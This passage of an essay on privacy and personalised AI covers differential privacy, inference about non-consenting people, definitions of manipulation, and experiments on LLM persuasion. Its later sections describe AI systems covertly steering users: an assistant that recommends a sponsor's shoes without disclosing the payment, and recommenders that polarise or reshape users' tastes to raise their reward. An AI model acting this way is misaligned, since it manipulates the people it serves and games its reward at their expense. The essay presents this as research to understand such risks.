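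They tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, using 50 choices from each of 1,800 users. GPT-4 compared summaries from the trained model with those from the model before preference training. At ε = 8, a small model won 63 per cent of the comparisons. At ε = 3 it won only 39 per cent, so training had made it worse. The researchers did not run this comparison at ε = 1, but the model would probably have done even worse, because with 50 choices per user the noise was about five times as large as at ε = 3.

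This method also protects only Ana's choices between answers, because it treats her requests as public. That may be reasonable for paid raters who judge prepared questions, but in a real conversation the request is often the most sensitive part. Cho and Sun give the example of a 35-year-old software engineer in the Bay Area who asks about changing his Parkinson's medication. Those details might identify him even without his name.

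Cho and Sun therefore protect the request, both answers and the choice between them. They train a preference model privately, then use it to pick the best of several answers from an ordinary public model. The second stage doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee because it doesn't use the original records. A system that looks up similar users uses the records for every answer, so each answer would need additional protection.

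After training on 32,000 comparisons, Cho and Sun's preference model identified the answer that people preferred 58.9 per cent of the time at ε = 0.5, 59.4 per cent at ε = 1 and 59.7 per cent at ε = 2, where a higher ε means weaker privacy. Two earlier private methods scored between 52 and 53 per cent, barely better than guessing. Since weakening the privacy protection hardly improved accuracy, the noise it adds was probably not the main obstacle. Cho and Sun suggest that their design limited accuracy, because it trained only a simple final layer on top of an existing language model.

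Their mathematical analysis gives some reason for optimism about large datasets. For n comparisons and a model with d adjustable numbers, the shortfall from the best achievable result is at most roughly

d/n + d/(n²ε²),

leaving out constants and logarithms. The first term is the ordinary error from limited data and the second is the cost of privacy. Doubling the data halves the first and quarters the second, so privacy becomes relatively cheap when many people contribute.

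However, Cho and Sun's guarantee covers one whole record at a time, so it weakens for someone who contributes many conversations. Zhang and colleagues protect all of a user's choices but none of the requests. Ana would need a guarantee that covers both her requests and her choices across all her conversations.

A system could hardly adapt its answers to Ana if everything it produced had to be nearly the same with or without her data. Engineers could avoid this problem by training the shared parts privately and using Ana's own weights only for answers that she sees. LoRe already separates the shared parts from each user's weights, so it would suit this approach.

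### Why the smoker's premium still rises

Differential privacy does not protect people from harm caused by a study's findings. Dwork (2011), one of its inventors, gives the example of a smoker called Mary, whose insurer raises her premiums after a study finds that smoking causes cancer. Her premiums rise whether or not her data were in the study, so the harm comes from the finding rather than from her participation. The finding also helps her, because it leads her to join a programme to give up smoking.

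The bus driver is in Mary's position. Suppose 2,000 of the 5,000 people with Parkinson's, or 40 per cent, asked about all three symptoms, compared with 2 per cent of other users. If 1 user in 200 has the disease, then out of 100,000 users, 500 have it and 200 of those ask all three questions, as do 1,990 of the other 99,500. The driver's estimated chance of having Parkinson's is therefore 200 out of 2,190, or about 9 per cent, up from 0.5 per cent before he asked anything.

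If the company deletes Ana's data, the figure of 40 per cent becomes 1,999 out of 4,999, or 39.99 per cent, and the driver's chance is still about 9 per cent. Differential privacy protects Ana because the result hardly depends on her data, and for the same reason it barely changes the prediction about the driver. A company could offer everyone in its data a strict differential privacy guarantee and still predict the driver's illness.

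### How much a person's contacts give away

*Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity* (Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell, 2017) studied how much could be predicted about someone without that person's own data. It used about 31 million Twitter posts by 927 people and the 15 accounts each of them mentioned most.

The researchers calculated a ceiling on how often any method could guess the next word in a person's posts, but did not build a system to make such guesses. They based the ceiling on how far sequences of words in the person's posts had already appeared in earlier posts by the same person or by their contacts. The ceiling averaged 53 per cent using the person's own earlier posts, and about the same using posts by eight or nine contacts instead. By extending the trend to more contacts, the researchers estimated that the ceiling would level off at 61 per cent using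 contacts' posts alone and at 64 per cent using the person's own posts as well. They concluded that contacts' posts alone could provide 95 per cent of the achievable accuracy.

That figure overstates how much contacts reveal about a person. Posts by randomly chosen strangers gave a ceiling of 51 per cent, or 80 per cent of the achievable accuracy, because people use many of the same phrases and discuss the same news. Contacts' posts raised the ceiling by about ten points, and the person's own posts added another three.

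Predicting words is also different from predicting an illness. The calculation left out the person's own posts, but the contacts had been talking to that person. Contacts who mentioned the person more often were more informative, and they would have written different posts if the person had never joined Twitter. Bagrow and colleagues acknowledge that leaving a platform changes what one's contacts post.

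### Whether other people's consent is enough

If a system can make sensitive predictions about people who never shared the relevant facts, a rule that asks each person's permission to use their own data may not protect them. The argument has three premises:

1. A system can infer a sensitive fact about me from data about other people, perhaps combined with something harmless about me.
2. Inferring it without my agreement can wrong me.
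3. Other people's consent covers the use of their data and can't authorise what someone does to me.

Therefore, a company can wrong me even if everyone whose data it learned from has consented, so individual consent is not enough.

The first premise is true in some cases, but how often depends on which fact is being inferred and from what data. The earlier study of real conversations with chatbots found that models could barely infer users' demographic traits. But an illness is much easier to infer from questions about symptoms than age or ethnicity is from ordinary conversation.

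Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum defended the third premise in 2014. They argued that when a few people disclose something about themselves, a company can learn to recognise it in the many who did not, an effect they called the tyranny of the minority. Each of the 5,000 patients makes a choice about their own data, but together their choices determine how much can be inferred from the driver's questions. The driver has no say in those choices, and keeping his own medical records private wouldn't change the result.

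Critics of the second premise can point out that people have always drawn conclusions about each other. A doctor who notices the driver's small handwriting may suspect Parkinson's because of what she has learned from other patients, and nobody thinks she has wronged him. Inference alone therefore isn't the problem. But the driver would expect a doctor to look for signs of illness, not an assistant that was helping him choose a pen. The premise is only that such an inference can wrong him, and whether it does depends largely on who makes it and what they do with it.

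A different objection is that the company knows nothing private about the driver, only that he has a 9 per cent chance of a disease. If he is healthy, there is no secret to expose. The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff, who introduced the idea of predictive privacy, focuses on how people are treated as a result of such predictions. He describes a "prediction gap" between a statistical finding about a group and a judgement about one person. The 9 per cent is a fact about people who ask these three questions. A bus company that refuses to employ the driver because of it is using that fact to judge him individually, which harms him even if he is healthy. About ten in eleven of the people it rejected on this basis would not have the disease.

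The driver typed the questions himself, but like the man who let his assistant read his calendar, he didn't agree to the inference by doing so. Nobody could have told him what the questions meant in combination until the company had studied the 5,000 patients.

The company could instead ask the driver for permission to make the inference. This would answer the argument in some cases, since an assistant can easily ask its own user. But asking "May I check whether you have signs of Parkinson's?" would reveal the suspected diagnosis. A general question about health would avoid this, but he would know less about what he was agreeing to. And an insurer that applies the same finding to people who have never used the assistant might not ask them at all.

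The strongest objection is that the argument seems to rule out medical research. Almost any finding about an illness can be used to predict things about people who weren't in the study, and researchers can't ask permission from everyone who might one day have the symptoms. But accepting the argument doesn't mean giving the driver a veto over the study. Learning that three symptoms often occur together is different from applying that knowledge to him, and he can object to a particular use of the finding without objecting to the research. Similarly, Mary can welcome the discovery that smoking causes cancer and still object to her higher premium.

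Some writers conclude that privacy also belongs to groups. *Group Privacy* (2017), edited by Linnet Taylor, Luciano Floridi and Bart van der Sloot, collects several versions of this view. Older ideas of group rights mostly concern groups whose members know they belong, such as religious communities. Software can create groups that nobody would recognise, such as people who ask about handwriting, sleep and smell. Their members can't organise to defend themselves because they don't know the group exists.

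It is hard to see how such a group could hold a right, since nobody speaks for it and its membership changes whenever the company adjusts the model. But the argument from consent doesn't depend on group rights, only on the claim that the driver and others like him can each suffer a wrong that no individual data donor has the power to prevent or permit. Thinking about the group is still useful in practice because an auditor can check how a company treats everyone with a certain pattern of questions, whereas a single driver would probably never notice how it treats him.

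The argument therefore holds for how companies use predictions, but it doesn't show that making a prediction is always wrong. If the driver asks the assistant what might explain his symptoms, it can reasonably suggest mentioning them to a doctor. The consent of 5,000 patients doesn't make it acceptable for the company to sell the same estimate to his employer. Ana could withdraw her data in protest, but the employer would still receive the same estimate.

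## Persuasion fitted to the person, and when it is manipulation

The bus driver's employer would use a prediction to make a decision about him, but a seller could use the same prediction to influence his own decisions. For example, a clinic that thinks he may have Parkinson's could offer him a private brain scan in an advertisement written for someone who fears losing his driving licence. Whether this would manipulate him depends on the definition of manipulation, which philosophers dispute. Experiments can test whether it would sell more scans than an ordinary advertisement, and the largest one suggests that personalisation adds little on average.

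### What makes influence manipulative

Most people would agree that manipulation somehow bypasses a person's judgement, but they disagree on what counts as bypassing it. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. The victim may lose money, but they consider the harm to autonomy deeper, because the person no longer fully makes the decision.

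This account explains why people feel like puppets when they discover what happened. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure seem manipulative even though they are obvious. A companion chatbot that tells a user how lonely it will be if they cancel their subscription is openly pressuring them to stay. Some philosophers therefore count pressure that falls short of coercion as manipulation too.

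It is also unclear what has to be hidden for influence to count as manipulation. A smoker who sees a diseased lung on a cigarette packet knows roughly who put it there and why, but probably not which psychological mechanism makes the picture effective. If every unnoticed mechanism counted, almost all communication would be manipulative. The account is more plausible if it covers only hidden facts that would change how the person treated the message if they were known, such as who is behind it or what they want to achieve.

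Another common view is that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this covers very little. It would include subliminal advertising if that worked as it does in films, but not guilt trips, because the person is still thinking. If bypassing reason means any influence other than rational argument, the definition is too broad, since it includes a shocking photograph in a campaign against texting while driving, or a smart suit at a job interview. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a better version by the philosopher Massimo Renzo, in which a manipulator intentionally interferes with a person's efforts to respond to their reasons. The manipulator may even rely on the person to reason well. For example, a salesman who pretends to share a customer's religion gives the customer a false premise and expects them to make the reasonable inference that he is trustworthy.

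Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, are interested in systems that manipulate people without their designers intending it, for example because training on user feedback rewarded it. They don't settle on one definition. They describe four features that a definition might use, each with its own difficulty:

- **Incentive:** the system would earn more reward in training by changing the person. A system may never act on such an incentive, though, and could manipulate someone without one.
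- **Intent:** the system behaves as if it were planning how its influence will serve some objective. This doesn't require consciousness, but nobody can simply read off a language model's plans.
- **Covertness:** the person doesn't know how the system is trying to change them. Researchers can ask people whether they noticed, but the question itself may prompt them to say yes.
- **Harm:** the person ends up worse off than they would have been otherwise. That requires a guess about how they would have changed anyway, since people's beliefs and tastes change without any manipulation.

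### A teacher, a seller and a sponsored answer

A teacher knows that a pupil loves football, so she explains negative numbers to him using goal difference. She intends to change what he believes, and she has an incentive because the school judges her by her results. He may not notice why she chose football. But the example exploits no weakness, and it helps him see for himself why three minus five is minus two. This should not count as manipulation under any of the accounts. The case is a useful check on them because a definition based only on whether influence is deliberate and unnoticed would classify much good teaching as manipulation.

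It is harder to judge whether a seller is manipulating someone. For example, a shop might learn from a man's searches that there has been a burglary on his street. At eleven at night, when his partner is away, it sends him an alarm discount that expires at midnight.

The same offer on a Monday morning, with accurate figures for local burglaries, would also use his worry, but it might do him a service. The problem is that the shop chose the hour and the deadline because he would be too frightened to compare prices. He can see the advertisement but not the reason for its timing, so it is manipulative by Susser and colleagues' definition. If manipulation has to bypass reason, and that means skipping deliberation altogether, the advertisement is not manipulative, because he does think about whether to buy. On Renzo's version it is, because the shop is trying to stop him from giving proper weight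 to the price. Of Carroll and colleagues' four features, incentive, intent and covertness are clearly present, but harm is uncertain, because he might have bought the same alarm the next day at the same price and been glad of it.

Suppose a runner with sore knees asks an assistant which shoes to buy. The assistant has data on her weight, routes and injury, and it recommends a pair with a soft heel that would suit her. The maker has paid for this recommendation. Another pair would suit her equally well and costs £40 less, but the assistant doesn't mention that pair or the payment.

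Everything the assistant told her is true, and she can weigh the reasons it gave, but not its reason for choosing that pair over the other one that fitted. She takes the recommendation for advice when it is partly an advertisement, so this is hidden influence, and it interferes with her attempt to choose well. The close fit with her profile makes the influence harder to detect, because a recommendation that suits her gives her no reason to be suspicious. The £40 is a measurable harm. If the assistant would have recommended the same shoes without the payment, her decision is the same and she has lost nothing, but she still lacks a fact she would want when deciding how far to trust it.

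One way to tell these cases apart is to ask whether the influence would still work if the influencer explained it fully. A pupil told "I used football because you like it" has just as good a reason to accept the mathematics, but a customer told "We waited until you were alone and frightened" probably wouldn't buy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a similar idea from the philosopher Alan Strudler, who thinks influence is manipulative if it works only because the person is unaware of it. The test misses the lonely chatbot, whose pressure works even when the user is aware of it, but it fits most of the worries about personalised persuasion, where the user doesn't know what information the system has.

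It also shows that manipulation and effectiveness are separate questions. The shop's midnight offer would be an attempt to manipulate the man even if he deleted it. A model could also become much more persuasive without manipulating anyone, by giving people better evidence.

### Three experiments on tailored persuasion

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports seven sub-studies with 1,788 people. In the first, GPT-3 wrote iPhone advertisements for opposite types of people, such as "someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic" and "someone who is reserved and quiet". Participants said which advertisement in each pair was more effective, then took a personality test. Extraverts tended to favour the advertisement for extraverts. Each additional standard deviation of extraversion moved a person's preference towards it by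 0.40 standard deviations, or 0.29 in a larger repeat with 471 people. Openness to experience and conscientiousness gave similar results, but agreeableness had no significant effect in either study.

The most realistic sub-study used the personality scores of 297 people who had taken the test six to nine months earlier. ChatGPT wrote each person an advertisement for a weekend in Rome based on their most extreme trait, and participants compared it with a generic one. Among the first advertisements people saw, tailored ones scored 0.43 points higher than generic ones on a seven-point scale, and people who saw them were willing to spend $117 more, on a slider that went up to $2,000. The differences were not significant for advertisements for trainers. Across all the sub-studies, 30 of 33 effects went in the expected direction and 20 were significant.

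In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 participants each debated either GPT-4 or another person live for about ten minutes. They argued a randomly assigned side of a question such as whether pupils should wear uniforms. In half the conditions, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and politics. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

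GPT-4 with personal information raised the odds of greater agreement with the opponent by 81.2 per cent, compared with a human opponent who had none. If the odds start even, that increase gives a probability of 64.4 per cent (1.812/2.812). The study also reports this figure as the share of cases in which personalised GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human, excluding those where the two were equally persuasive.

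But that comparison changes both the debater and the information. To isolate the effect of personalisation, we need to compare GPT-4 with the information to GPT-4 without it. The original article reported that this difference was significant, with a P value of 0.04. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) reported in *Author Correction* that this was a calculation error and the correct value was 0.07. They estimate that the information raised the odds by 48.7 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval −2.9 to +127.6 per cent). By the same conversion as before, the personalised version would win about 60 per cent of the contests that were not ties, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 49 to 69 per cent. The study therefore doesn't establish whether the personal information helped.

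A month after the correction, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) still cited the 81.2 per cent figure to support the claim that personalisation is "a decisive factor".

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had far more statistical power. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models, which tried to move them towards a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

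Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, with a confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. The researchers tried it in three ways. First, they put the participant's initial opinion and stated reasons into the prompt. Second, they trained models on conversations labelled with that information and nine further facts, such as age and political party. Third, they used the same information to train a preference model that picked the reply most likely to persuade that participant. None of the three methods added more than one point in any experiment.

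Other changes had much larger effects. A model told to be as persuasive as possible shifted people's views by 8.34 points, and one told to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted them by 10.60. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate, which threatens people's judgement more directly than anything the study found about personal data.

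### Why the results look so different

| Study | What the model knew | What the tailored version competed with | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues | Usually one personality trait or moral value | Mostly messages for other types of people, but generic ones in the last sub-study | Rated persuasiveness and hypothetical spending | 20 of 33 effects significant |
| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic facts | GPT-4 without those facts | Agreement before and after a debate | Odds up 48.7%, not significant |
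| Hackenburg and colleagues | Opinion and reasons, sometimes with nine other facts | The same approach without personal information | Agreement after a conversation | Up 0.43 points out of 100 |

The comparison matters most for Matz and colleagues' results. If an introvert prefers the advertisement for introverts to the one for extraverts, either the first attracted them or the second put them off. Matz and colleagues acknowledge that most of their sub-studies can't show which happened.

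*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) compared generic appeals with appeals tailored to the right or wrong group. It sorted Americans into 24 groups by age, gender, politics and religiosity. Each person read six short appeals for cancer charities, written by people or by GPT-4.5. Some were generic, some were written for the reader's own group, and some were written for a very different group. Participants then divided a real bonus of ten cents between themselves and the charities. In the first experiment, with 658 people, appeals aimed at the wrong group raised less than generic ones. In the second, with 642, appeals aimed at the right group raised more than generic ones. Tailoring can therefore help, but not reliably, and using a wrong profile can be worse than using none. This matters for assistants because they are poor at guessing users' demographic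 traits from ordinary conversation.

People can also rate a message as persuasive without changing their opinion or behaviour. Matz and colleagues found stronger effects on rated persuasiveness than on willingness to pay. In the sub-study where each of 320 people saw only one advertisement and one political speech, matching raised the ratings but had no significant effect on what people would spend or donate. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* similarly reports higher persuasiveness ratings for political advertisements that matched people's openness to experience, in samples of 440 and 804.

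The evidence doesn't show that richer information helps more. In the largest study, the models often had the person's exact opinion and the reasons for it, which should be more useful in an argument than knowing that someone is extraverted, but they still gained less than a point.

Part of the reason may be that a conversation is already personal. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversation was more persuasive than a 200-word message, by 41 per cent for GPT-4o and 52 per cent for GPT-4.5. The conversations averaged seven turns. Someone who opposes a new railway will usually say why within the first two, and the model can then answer that objection without a profile. The "unpersonalised" model therefore soon has much of the information that the personalised one was given at the start. This can't be the whole explanation, because tailoring to demographic attributes also made no difference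 in earlier work with single political messages, where the model received no information from the reader. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts stress that they had tested only one model and one way of prompting it, and that they expected others to find some advantage from tailoring.

The three studies conflict less than they appear to. Salvi and colleagues had only 150 debates in each condition, so their estimate is uncertain enough to be compatible with almost no effect. Matz and colleagues mostly measured something other than changes in political opinion. The best current estimate for political opinions is therefore a small positive effect. The effect may be larger for holidays and other purchases, but the evidence there is mainly what people said they would spend.

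*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) tests whether models are more persuasive than people, not whether personal information makes models more persuasive. It found insufficient evidence of an overall difference between models and people, which is a further reason not to treat a comparison between a personalised model and a human as a measure of the effect of personalisation.

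### Heartbeats and daily conversations

A profile written in advance may also be the wrong kind of information, since a good human persuader watches the other person's face and adjusts. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4 Turbo similar live feedback in *Sensed but Not Told*. Twenty-four people wore a virtual-reality headset and argued with the model about opinions they held. In half the conversations, the model received the headset's measurements of their heart rate and pupils, with instructions to infer their state, choose a suitable tone and not mention the signals. During the first two conversations, participants didn't know that the model could receive these measurements.

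In those two conversations, people rated the model 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had the signals. Across all four, opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the model's side with the signals than without. They moved at least one point that way in 25 of 47 conversations with the signals and 12 of 46 without.

These are large effects from a very small sample, and the signals may not have caused them. The model was told to adapt its tone only when it also received the signals, so the experiment changed both. Without the signals, 92 per cent of the model's replies in the transcripts contained a question mark, compared with 68 per cent with them. People may have been responding to a more assertive opponent, in which case a model could get the same result without a sensor. Giving the model another participant's signals in some conversations would help to show whether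 the signals matter.

Even so, this experiment comes closest to the philosophers' idea of manipulation, because the influence was hidden and used signals that people can't easily control. After the researchers told participants about the sensing, the model's advantage in rated persuasiveness shrank to 0.33 points and was no longer significant. There was no clear evidence that its effect on opinions shrank too. Since everyone heard about the sensing halfway through, tiredness or boredom could also explain the change in ratings. But telling people about an influence may make them think less of the persuader without making them resist.

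Matz and colleagues found something similar with advertisements. Telling people that an AI had written the advertisements, or even that it had tailored them to particular personalities, made no significant difference to how strongly people preferred those that matched their own personality. By Strudler's test, this counts against calling the advertisements manipulative, because their effect didn't depend on the reader's ignorance. It also suggests that a notice may not protect people from tailored messages they would rather not be swayed by.

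All these encounters were brief, whereas people return to an assistant every day. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), 992 people talked to a language model about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five days. One group's model remembered the earlier sessions, another's had a summary of a long questionnaire, and a third group's had no personal information. Repeated use affected how competent and useful people found the model, and how close they felt to it, more than personalisation did. The personalised groups did differ in their attitudes to sharing information and seeking advice, and the two methods had different effects. The study didn't try to persuade people, and five days is still short, but it suggests that some of the influence people attribute to being known by an assistant comes from talking to it a lot.

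### What a small average can hide

An extra 0.43 points is negligible for one person but can add up across a large campaign. If a campaign held such conversations with ten million people, and each point on the scale meant that one person in 100 changed sides (a generous assumption), personalisation would win over an extra 43,000 people. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after a month, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. If the extra effect of personalisation fades at the same rate, between 15,000 and 18,000 of those people would still be on the campaign's side after a month.

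That could decide a close vote, but the estimate assumes that ten million people would spend nine minutes arguing with a campaign's chatbot and that the other side had no chatbot. By the same arithmetic, telling the model to use more facts would win over about 229,000 people, so a campaign with limited resources should work on that first. It could also do both, and once a company has the profiles, using them costs almost nothing.

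An average can also conceal a large effect on a few people. If personal information had no effect on 95 per cent of participants and moved the other 5 per cent by 8.6 points, the average would again be 0.43. The published results don't show that such a group exists. But the participants were mostly paid volunteers discussing politics, charities and consumer goods, and their responses are a poor guide to how a person in debt responds to an offer of credit. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* similarly warns against applying effect sizes from political debates to health.

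The man from the section on privacy sees a counsellor about his gambling. A betting company that knew this could send him a free bet on a Thursday evening, just after his appointment. Most people would ignore the offer, so a trial on the general public would show almost no effect, but he might lose his savings. The offer would also be manipulative on nearly any account, because the company would have picked him for his weakness and concealed that it had done so. The average effect of personalisation is the wrong measure of the risk to people like him, which depends on whether anybody can find them and profit from what they find.

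### Advertising in assistants

Companies that run assistants have begun to use conversations to choose advertisements. Meta announced in October 2025 that, from 16 December, it would use people's conversations with its AI to select the posts and advertisements they see on its other services. Its example was someone who chats about hiking and later sees advertisements for boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about subjects such as religion, health and politics this way.

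OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT with adults in the United States on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan. It said the advertisements would be labelled, appear below the answer and not influence it, and that it would not sell users' data to advertisers. Users would be able to turn off personalised advertisements.

Promises of this kind mostly concern who sees the data, which matters particularly given the trackers on chatbot sites described earlier. But an advertiser can exploit the gambler's conversations without reading them, by asking for the customers most likely to respond. The company's system can then find him without revealing why. Leaving out health would protect him if the system recognised his questions as health questions, but someone who asks how to consolidate his loans may look like an ordinary prospect for a lender.

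Labelling an advertisement partly addresses the complaint about hidden influence, since the user knows that somebody paid for it. But the label doesn't explain why this person is seeing this advertisement now, which the man in the burglar alarm example would need to know. The boot advertisement is fairly harmless, since the hiker probably wants boots and would hardly be shocked to learn how it was targeted at her.

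The promise that advertisers will not affect the answers matters more, because it separates OpenAI's stated design from the case of the runner and her shoes, but it is also the hardest for a user to check. In Hagar's experiment on election news, one remembered sentence about a favourite publisher made that publisher more prominent in the answers. A sentence about a sponsor might work just as well. The runner would see only a sensible recommendation for sore knees and have no other answer to compare it with. An auditor could test for this influence by asking for shoes many times on behalf of the same invented runner, both during the sponsor's campaign and after it ended.

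## Systems that change the preferences they learn

An assistant that serves someone every day might change what that person wants, which is called a preference shift. Suppose Tom wants to learn to cook and asks his assistant each evening what to have for dinner. It keeps suggesting ready meals, and after a month he no longer cares about cooking. The sponsor, by contrast, could change which shoes the runner bought while she still wanted a pair that suited her sore knees.

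### Learning, persuasion and habit

Tom could also end up eating more ready meals without any change in his aims. If he learned that they cost less than the ingredients, he might buy them to save money, and he would go back to cooking if that became cheaper. The distinction between changing what someone knows and changing what they want isn't sharp, because learning can also create new wants. Someone who learns to taste the difference between fresh and dried pasta may come to prefer fresh.

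A friend might deliberately persuade him to spend his evenings with his children instead, giving reasons that he could dispute. An assistant can also shift preferences by persuasion, but what it offers day after day may shift them without any argument and without anyone intending it.

Habit can change people's behaviour without changing their preferences. Tom might order a curry at six every evening without thinking and still wish that he cooked. A system that records only his orders can't distinguish this habit from a change of taste. It also can't distinguish a change of taste from its own earlier mistake about his preferences, since he may never have liked cooking as much as he said.

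A preference shift can be good for someone. If an assistant gradually gets a child to enjoy reading, few parents will complain.

### How shifting Tom can score higher than serving him

When a company rewards a system for satisfying users, it adds up their ratings. The total rises when the system's suggestions fit users' preferences better, but also when those preferences become easier to fit.

Suppose Tom rates his assistant from 0 to 10 at the end of each month. Recipes are hard to match to his skill and his free time, so he gives them 6. While he still wants to cook, he gives ready meals 3. But a month of ready meals puts him off cooking, and he then gives them 10, because they never go wrong. Over two months the totals are

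recipes in both months: 6 + 6 = 12

ready meals in both months: 3 + 10 = 13.

A system that maximises the total rating over a year will choose ready meals. They score three points less than recipes in the first month but four points more in each later month, for a total of 113 against 72. A system that maximises only the first month's rating will choose recipes, which score 6 against 3 for ready meals. A system that maximises the total over two months, with the second month's rating multiplied by a fraction γ, will choose ready meals when 3 + 10γ is greater than 6 + 6γ, or when γ is above 0.75.

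Nobody has to design the system to do this. Training varies the system's behaviour and reinforces whatever raises the total, and a 10 from Tom adds the same amount regardless of why he gave it.

### Why looking only one step ahead may not help

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, show how the simple safeguard suggested by the arithmetic, training the system only on the next rating, can fail. They consider recommenders that engineers judge by how accurately they predict clicks. Such a system can improve by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict. It can also change who its users are. If everyone who wanted to cook gave up on Tom's assistant, its average rating might rise although nobody's tastes had changed.

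Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "revealed" if a system with unlimited data and capacity would learn to act on it, and "hidden" if it would not. They built very small test problems to find out which training methods reveal an incentive. In one, a program plays the prisoner's dilemma against its later self. Defecting always gives a higher reward in the current round, but cooperating increases the reward available in the next. A program that considers only the current round should therefore defect every time.

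Simple learning methods generally behaved as intended. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. This could make the programs cooperate. Each copy still learned only from the current round, but the selection compared results after many rounds, so it favoured copies whose choices happened to improve later rounds. In a simulated news service, the same addition made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further.

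Something similar could happen with ordinary training methods. If a company trains several versions of an assistant to get a high rating for the next response, then keeps the version whose users are most satisfied after three months, it is also selecting for long-term effects on those users.

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues tried moving each program to a different copy of its environment at every step, so that it could not benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in the small problems but not in the simulated news service. It would also be a poor fit for a personal assistant, which is supposed to stay with one person.

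### A recommender that polarises people first

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, study systems that do plan ahead. They call it "user tampering" when a recommender changes someone's opinions as part of a strategy to get more engagement later. The recommendations affect the person's opinions, which affect their later clicks and so the system's reward.

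Their test for whether a system exploits this route compares it with the same system trained in a hypothetical world where recommendations can't affect what people want. If the two would recommend different things in any situation, the real system is exploiting its influence. By this test, Tom's assistant is exploiting its influence, because if ready meals didn't change his tastes, two months of them would score 3 + 3 = 6 and the assistant would choose recipes instead.

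Kasirzadeh and Evans also ran a simulation in which a program recommended 30 political posts to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user started with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10 per cent chance for each of the other two kinds. Seeing posts from the opposing side made users more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a 75 per cent chance.

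The program learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the session finding out which side a user was on. In the second quarter it mostly recommended posts from the opposite side, which users rarely clicked on, and in the second half it recommended posts from their own side. It did this with left-wing and right-wing users, including types that were not in its training, but not with the centrist, whom it could not polarise. The arithmetic is the same as in Tom's case. Thirty left-wing posts would get about 12 clicks from the strongly left-wing user. If showing eight right-wing posts first raised the chance of that user clicking on a left-wing post to 75 per cent, the session would get about 17 clicks.

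This shows that a standard learning method can find such a strategy where one exists. The researchers built the polarising effect into their simulated users, so the result isn't evidence that such a strategy exists on real platforms. The experiments described earlier, which used a YouTube-like site, found no detectable polarisation from more partisan recommendations.

Most fixes for reward tampering, a related problem, don't work here. If a system tampered with its reward by falsifying its click count, engineers could try to protect the counter. In Tom's case, the count is correct, and he really does give a 10. One proposed fix that might work is to model a person's tastes at the start and reward the system for what that model predicts the person would like. Changing Tom's tastes would then not increase the system's reward. But if he took up baking on his own, the system would still be rewarded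 for serving his old tastes.

### Which Tom should count

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) examine that difficulty in general. Training usually assumes one fixed reward function that scores everything a system does. They replace it with a family of functions R_θ, where θ represents the person's current state of mind, including their tastes, beliefs and mood. The system's actions can change θ, so the same action may score well with a person at one time and badly later.

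Engineers then have to decide whose scores to add up. For Tom, the choice determines which plan is best:

| Whose ratings count | Recipes in both months | Ready meals in both months |
|---|---|---|
| Tom as he is each month | 12 | 13 |
| Tom as he was at the start | 12 | 6 |
| Tom as he is at the end | 12 | 20 |

Both rows favour changing Tom. Carroll and colleagues compare the top row to recommenders that plan ahead for clicks, because each click reflects what the person likes at that moment. They compare the bottom row to the usual training of chat assistants, because raters judge an answer after it has affected them.

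The approach in the middle row looks safer, but it treats a person's initial preferences as final. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a therapy chatbot that learns what a user called Charlie likes while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would keep encouraging those patterns even after he began to doubt them. Satisfying someone's earlier preferences can also make them miserable later. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that scores everything by his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

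We can't tell from the scores alone which row is right. Suppose a woman eats mostly ready meals and her assistant keeps suggesting recipes. She rates the recipes 3 in the first month, discovers that she loves cooking, and rates them 10 in the second. Her scores are the same as Tom's, but most people would say the assistant had helped her. Anyone who objects to what happened to Tom needs a reason other than the scores, such as how the change came about or whether cooking is better for him.

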